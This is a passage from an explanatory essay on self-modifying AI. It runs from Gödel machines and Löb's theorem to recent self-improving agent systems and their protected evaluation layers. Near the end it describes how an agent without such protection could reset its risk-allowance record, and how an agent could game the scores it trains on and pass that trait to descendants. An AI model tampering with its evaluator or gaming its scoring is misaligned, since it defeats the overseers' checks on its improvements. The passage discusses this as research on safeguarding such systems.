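A derived axiom saves time but doesn't let the agent prove anything new. An axiom that doesn't follow from the old ones fails the inclusion test, as $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ did in the delivery example.

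Forbidding changes to the meta-system slows the agent down as well as limiting what it can prove. If $T$ is consistent, adding $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ as an axiom gives much shorter proofs of some theorems that $T$ could already prove, and no computable function of the new proof's length bounds the length of the old one. An agent that is not allowed to add the axiom might have no practical way to find such a theorem, even though its own theory proves it.

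Yudkowsky used the Gödel machine only as an illustration and wasn't asking how to patch it. He wanted an AI to weigh intuitionistic against classical mathematics, and that choice has practical consequences. Here is a classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power $\sqrt{2}$ gives 2, which is rational. The proof doesn't settle which case holds, so it doesn't identify an example, as an intuitionistic proof would have to. An agent that wants to use the answer might prefer intuitionistic proofs, while one that only needs to know whether an answer exists might prefer classical proofs, which are often easier to find.

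To choose between them, an agent would have to compare what each is good for, which the inclusion test doesn't do. Changing the logic also wouldn't remove the self-trust problem. A participant in *AI reflection problem* thought that Löb's theorem still holds in intuitionistic logic, and the derivation given earlier supports this, because every step uses only "if … then" reasoning.

Fidika argues that no division into levels lets a machine outgrow its own limits. His argument uses complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. His problem, $P$, is to find the first string of $n$ bits that no shorter program can print, where $n$ is larger than the machine and the problem combined. If the machine takes up 8 million bits and the problem 1,000, then $n$ could be 9 million. The machine and the problem together form a program shorter than $n$ bits that prints the machine's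 answer, so that answer must be wrong. A correct answer exists, because there are more strings of $n$ bits than programs shorter than $n$ bits. Someone on the list had suggested accepting a string that was *probably* right, but Fidika replied that this doesn't help, because whichever string the machine prints will be wrong for the same reason.

He began by saying that he barely understood the theory he was using. His main argument is correct, and his claim that a machine can't raise its complexity by rewriting itself is nearly correct. Without input, the machine's initial code and $t$ determine its state after $t$ steps, so its complexity can rise by only about $\log_2 t$ bits, or about 60 bits after $10^{18}$ steps.

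But complexity measures the length of a program's shortest description, not what the program can do. A verifier may run a thousand times faster than the one it replaces without needing a longer description. A machine could become far better at planning rounds, proving theorems or designing hardware while its complexity hardly changed. It would still fail at $P$, but nobody needs it to solve $P$.

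The argument also depends on the machine getting no help from outside, as Fidika recognised. If *any* string that no much shorter program can print would solve the problem, a machine with a coin can almost certainly solve it in $n$ tosses, because fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Fidika concluded that a machine must get complexity from its environment, and that waiting for feedback would rule out a "hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid burst of self-improvement. That doesn't follow, because many improvements need no extra complexity, and a camera that records one megabyte a day takes in as many bits each day as the whole 8-million-bit machine contains.

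Schmidhuber's machine can record what it observes as theorems, so its knowledge of the world can grow while its axioms stay the same. A designer could use this to let in new mathematics too. For each sentence $A$, the theory could include the axiom "if the operators type $A$ at this keyboard, then $A$". If the operators typed $\mathrm{Con}(T)$, where $T$ is this enlarged theory, the agent could use it as a premise without changing its verifier. The operators would then decide what the agent believes. If they typed a sentence that the theory refutes, the theory would become inconsistent, and the agent could justify any rewrite.

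### Does something always have to stay fixed?

A machine may be unable to make everything about itself changeable, even if its designers want it to. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) argues that self-modification is always one part of a system acting on another, and that the part making the change must stay as it is at least until the change is complete. On this account, even the Gödel machine depends on a fixed background for its proofs that a change is beneficial.

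Perrier's mathematics concerns what happens when a system changes the tests by which it tells its own features apart. It treats an update $U$ and a self-description $R$ as operations, and compares the two orders in which the system can carry them out:

$$[U, R] = UR - RU$$

The result is zero if the order makes no difference. Perrier proves that it is generally not zero if the self-description is built from those tests and the update changes them. For example, suppose the delivery agent calls a verifier "fast" if it checks a proof in under five seconds, and an update lowers the limit to half a second. A verifier that takes one second is fast if the agent describes itself first and carries the description through the update unchanged, but slow if the agent updates first and then describes itself.

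This result concerns self-description and doesn't limit how much a system can improve. The agent in the example has merely adopted a higher standard. Perrier also concludes that nothing unconditionally secures the identity of a system that can change its own tests, but the theorems only narrow down what could secure it. A serial number that no operation alters would meet the formal definition, even if the agent replaced everything else.

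It is plausible that the modifying part must stay fixed during a single change, but this doesn't require the same part to stay fixed forever. Two programs could take turns rewriting each other, each staying unchanged while it rewrites the other. After two turns, there might be nothing left of either original program.

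## What have built systems shown about fixed and editable meta levels?

Since 2025, several groups have built self-improving programs modeled on the Gödel machine, but these programs evaluate rewrites by measured performance instead of proof. They provide evidence on whether a fixed meta level limits improvement, but not on the self-trust problem, because they don't rely on the premise that their own proofs are right.

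Most of these systems consist of a large language model and a harness, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools and sets the order in which it uses them. The model is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same throughout the run, so all the improvement happens in the harness.

The researchers call the part that does the work the task agent, and the part that writes new versions the meta agent. Yudkowsky divides the system slightly differently. The meta agent, which proposes rewrites, corresponds to the proof searcher in his object system, while his meta-system corresponds to whatever decides which rewrites to keep. A comparison between a fixed and an editable meta agent is therefore mostly about the searcher.

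### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Their system keeps an archive of agents and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a child.
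3. The system tests the child on coding tasks, starting with ten and adding more if the child does well.

A rewritten agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below the version it came from. A bad rewrite does little harm, because a program outside the agent keeps the earlier versions.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in Python, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. The changes also helped when the agent used other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved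 one solved 59.5%.

In a control experiment, the first agent made all the modifications. Its descendants improved in the early iterations, but the gains then tapered off, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. This is direct evidence that a fixed modifier can limit how much a system improves. However, Zhang and colleagues had deliberately made the first agent simple, so the experiment measures the effect of freezing a poor modifier. A second control let the agents modify themselves but kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, and it also did worse than the full system.

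### Putting the meta agent inside the program

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself because it is tested on writing code and also modifies itself by writing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that became better at poetry wouldn't necessarily become better at rewriting itself. They also note that the Darwin Gödel Machine wasn't fully editable, because no agent could alter the handwritten step that turned test results into an instruction for the next change.

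The new version, DGM-H, puts the task agent and the meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can edit all of it. This brought no visible gain over the original system on coding. DGM-H's median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as large an improvement as the original system made.

They then tried two other tasks together. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it writes the reward function that a simulated four-legged robot learns from. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, and the final test was to write one for getting the robot's torso as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 iterations, with 95% confidence intervals.

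| System | What it can't edit in the meta level | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | – | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM-H | Nothing | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| DGM-H with a fixed meta agent | The whole meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An instruction step written for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
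| The same, customised by hand | An instruction step written for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

DGM-H beats the version with a fixed meta agent by a wide margin, but the scores of zero exaggerate the difference. The first agent scores 0.0 on paper review because its answers aren't in the required format, so random guessing would score higher. In the median run, the fixed meta agent still hadn't fixed the format after 100 iterations. A child that failed the first few tests on either task also got no credit for the remaining tests on both, which makes it hard for a weak modifier to get started.

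The last row is more informative. When people wrote a good fixed step for these tasks, the older system came close to DGM-H, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The other differences were significant at the 5% level by a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. (If that test paired the five runs, an exact two-sided version couldn't give a p-value below 0.0625, so the result presumably comes from a one-sided test or an approximation.) A fixed meta level seems to reduce performance a lot if it is badly suited to the task and only a little if it is well suited. But even the customised system doesn't have a completely fixed meta level, because the agent that carries out the instructions can still rewrite itself.

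A further experiment tested what the meta agents had learned. Zhang and colleagues moved agents from these runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the meta agent while it spent 50 iterations producing new task agents. They measured how much the test score rose:

- With the original meta agent and task agent, the median gain was 0.0.
- With only the task agent from the earlier runs, it was 0.100.
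- With only the meta agent from the earlier runs, it was 0.620.
- With both, it was 0.630.

The evolved meta agents had acquired habits that help with any task. One had written code to track scores across generations. Another kept notes, and in one of them it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

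In this experiment, the successful meta agents were frozen. Transferred agents that were instead allowed to keep editing themselves reached a median score of 0.640 after 200 iterations, hardly better than the 0.630 that frozen ones reached after 50. Agents that started from scratch and edited themselves for 200 iterations reached 0.610, which was not significantly worse. There may not have been much room for further gains, since a grader that people designed for the task scored 0.670. Still, editing the meta agent seems to matter mainly for finding a good one, and these results don't show that it must stay editable afterwards.

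That falls short of recursive improvement. As evidence of it, *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improvement in robotics, requires that the method be revised repeatedly, with each revision inherited and each improving later adaptation. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that revises its skills and, on a second timescale, its procedure for revising them. On three benchmarks, it outperforms a version that revises only its skills. But the headline gains of 23.54, 16.09 and 1.92 percentage points are measured against the bare model, so they don't isolate the effect of an editable procedure. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a system that also revises its own scheduler, and reports a 3.6-point advantage over the best fixed pipeline.

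*Dalek* (2026) summarises results that are less favourable to self-modification. STOP, an early system in which an improver takes its own code as input, got better over successive rounds with GPT-4 but worse with weaker models. Another study gave different methods equal feedback and computing budgets, and found that automatically rewriting the harness doesn't consistently beat using more computation on each answer. Some of the apparent benefit of self-modification may therefore come from the extra computation.

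### Does a good score predict good descendants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their own scores. In its SWE-bench run, the agents produced at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but an agent descended from them beat all its predecessors.

Researchers at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, found that an agent's score is generally a poor guide to how well its descendants perform, and they designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine to address this problem. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the name to the biologist Huxley's notion of a clade, which here means an agent and all its descendants.

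Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its three children solve 24 of 60, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its three children solve 36 of 60. A's own score is higher, 50% to 40%, but B's clade solves 44 of 80 tasks (55%) compared with 34 of 80 (42.5%) for A's, so B looks like the better parent.

The machine also has to allow for having few results from young clades, so it uses Thompson sampling, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and another chance.

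The KAUST group proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this clade measure could simulate the Gödel machine. This makes sense because Schmidhuber's target theorem also covers everything a rewrite leads to later. In practice, the system they built can only estimate the value from the descendants it has already produced.

This finding matters for the two-part design, because an agent whose expected-utility test ignores later rewrites would choose A over B.

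### A fixed operation applied to its own products

Meta^n, which Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang introduced in 2026, never edits its meta level. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), its one fixed operation reads the current solver's code and a record of the solver's behavior, then writes a new layer on top. Each layer consists of a strategy for preparing each problem and a library of helper functions. The operation repeats this on the enlarged solver until further layers no longer improve the score on a validation set.

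The argument for Meta^n's design is that a self-editing system must leave part of its editing machinery unchanged to stay stable, which in practice limits it to about two levels. Meta^n can have more because each layer is an ordinary product of the same operation. The layers also take on different roles, such as strategist or librarian, without being told to.

Kim and colleagues tested Meta^n on eight families of benchmarks with two language models, and it did better than earlier self-improving agents on all of them. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are hard to solve with memorised skills, it was the only method to score above zero. The methods that scored zero included Gödel Agent, a 2025 program that rewrites its own code as it runs. When the researchers removed parts of Meta^n, they found that most of the benefit of recursion came from the information each layer passes to the next.

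The comparison with Gödel Agent shows that a fixed operation can compete with self-editing ones, but it isn't a controlled test of fixed against editable meta levels, since the two systems differ in many other ways. A fixed operation can still write a harmful layer, and the system relies on the validation score to detect it. Envisioning therefore goes too far in claiming that the operation can't destabilise the system because it never changes.

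There is also a theoretical reason to expect fixed operations to achieve a lot. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) concludes that one fixed program could simulate the whole of a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, including any edits to its improver, as long as the model and the test feedback stay the same. So an editable meta level can make a system faster at finding improvements, but it doesn't let the system produce new kinds of program. Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors argue that a fixed meta agent confines a system within the boundaries of that agent's design, which can't be quite right in terms of what is computable.

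### Acceptance rules with a limited risk of error

The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts children based on noisy scores, so some of its apparent improvements will be due to luck. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine has a stricter acceptance rule, which works more like a proof verifier.

Suppose the delivery agent wants to replace its route planner. It first fixes the candidate, then runs both planners on $n$ randomly chosen mornings that played no part in choosing the candidate. Each planner scores between 0 and 1 each morning, and $X_i$ is the candidate's score minus the present planner's on morning $i$. In the simplest version of the rule, the agent adopts the candidate if the average difference satisfies

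$$\bar X_n \;>\; \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha_k)}{n}}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the risk of error that the agent allows for its $k$-th test. A candidate that is no better passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$.

An agent that tested a thousand useless candidates at a risk of 5% each could adopt about 50 of them. This is why all the tests share one total allowance, $\delta$, for example through the schedule

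$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the first test gets an allowance of 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0005. The chance that the agent ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%. The tests don't have to be independent of each other, but a failed test also uses up its allowance.

Later candidates therefore need larger gains. With 1,000 mornings per test, the first candidate needs an average gain of more than 8.6 percentage points, and the tenth needs more than 12.4.

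A second version lets the agent look at the results as they come in. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fraction $\lambda$ of its money on the candidate each morning, which multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda X_i$. If the candidate is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. With $\alpha_k = 0.025$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the stake has to reach 40, which takes ten straight mornings on which only the candidate succeeds. (This resembles the martingale that Steinhardt suggested in 2013.)

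Wu and colleagues tried the rule on an image classifier. On 25,000 sampled images, a version with a new learning rate corrected 3,941 of its parent's errors and made 954 new ones, so the system adopted it. The next candidate had looked slightly better during development, but in the test it corrected 401 errors and made 405 new ones, so the system kept the version it had.

They also ran 2,000 simulated histories of a program that adjusts its own settings for numerical integration. When the program adopted any change that looked good in a quick screening, 76.5% of the histories included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. Under the statistical rule, none did, and the final success rate was slightly higher, at 77.66% against 75.82%. The statistical rule took about nine times as many evaluations. A simpler rule, which tested each change at 5% without any overall limit, did just as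 well in this experiment with less work.

In other simulations, the overall limit did reduce the share of histories with errors, from 3–4% to about 0.2%. But almost all the errors it prevented were changes that neither helped nor hurt, and it also blocked useful changes, which lowered final performance. So the limit does guarantee a bound on total risk, but the experiments don't show that this is usually worth the lost performance.

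Unlike Schmidhuber's theorem, the guarantee covers only the score on the specified test, not how a change affects the search for later changes. If there is a cap on how strong the evidence from any single test can be, the expected number of changes the machine ever adopts is also finite, because the allowance eventually becomes so small that even a real improvement can hardly ever pass. The machine that descends from Theory-1,000,000 faces a similar limit, but here the designer can avoid it by allowing larger tests.

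Sengupta built a similar rule into a larger system in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026). A frozen language model proposes changes to its own harness, such as how many steps it may take on a task. A simple test doesn't address the risk that the model learns to exploit the test's remaining room for error, or that an edit changes the conditions under which the system judges that edit. Sengupta corrects for the changed conditions but doesn't claim to have proved the combined system safe.

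### What stays out of the agent's reach

The Statistical Gödel Machine has a protected verification layer, as Wu and colleagues call it, which seems to match Yudkowsky's idea of a meta-system. The layer contains the evaluator, the access to test data, the acceptance rule and the record of how much of its risk allowance the machine has used. The agent can't rewrite any of it, and a result under the old acceptance rule doesn't authorise a new rule. Without this protection, the agent could restore its full allowance by resetting the record after every failed test.

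Yudkowsky's inclusion test would fit this design. Suppose the agent could install a new acceptance rule if it proved that, on any evidence, the new rule accepts only what the old one would. Each test would then be at least as strict as before, so the total risk would still be at most $\delta$. The agent could adopt a faster evaluator without proving that either rule is reliable.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-H also can't edit the benchmark, the main rule for choosing parents or the underlying model. The benchmark and selection rule determine which agents produce descendants, which is part of a meta-system's job, but neither forbids a rewrite for being harmful. To protect against harm, the researchers rely on human oversight and a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and network access.

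The frozen model is a different kind of fixed part. It does most of the reasoning, and every new harness depends on it, but it doesn't select which rewrites to keep. *RSIFlow* (2026) describes another system in which the meta agent evolves only through its harness. Freezing the model limits what such an agent can become but provides no assurance about its rewrites.

Some researchers have begun to make the selection rule editable. SkyDiscover's *EvoX* (2026) evolves the strategy that decides which earlier solutions to build on and what kinds of change to try. It outperformed several systems, including AlphaEvolve, on about 200 optimisation tasks. Zhang, Zhao and their co-authors have preliminary results on an editable rule for choosing parents. In both cases, the agent gains more control over its search, but an outside score still determines what counts as success.

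*MetaRSI / RSI2* splits every loop of its system in the same way, into a part where a model proposes changes and a protected part where fixed code decides on them. The original Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests a similar future safeguard, in which an unmodifiable part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest.

Preventing an agent from editing its evaluator stops it from rewriting its score, but not from exploiting the way it is scored. Zhang and colleagues hid the final test tasks from their agents, but note that an agent could still game the scores it trains on. If an agent changed itself to score well without doing the task, it would pass that change on to its descendants, just as the machine with the wrong sign in its utility function would keep pressing the shock button.
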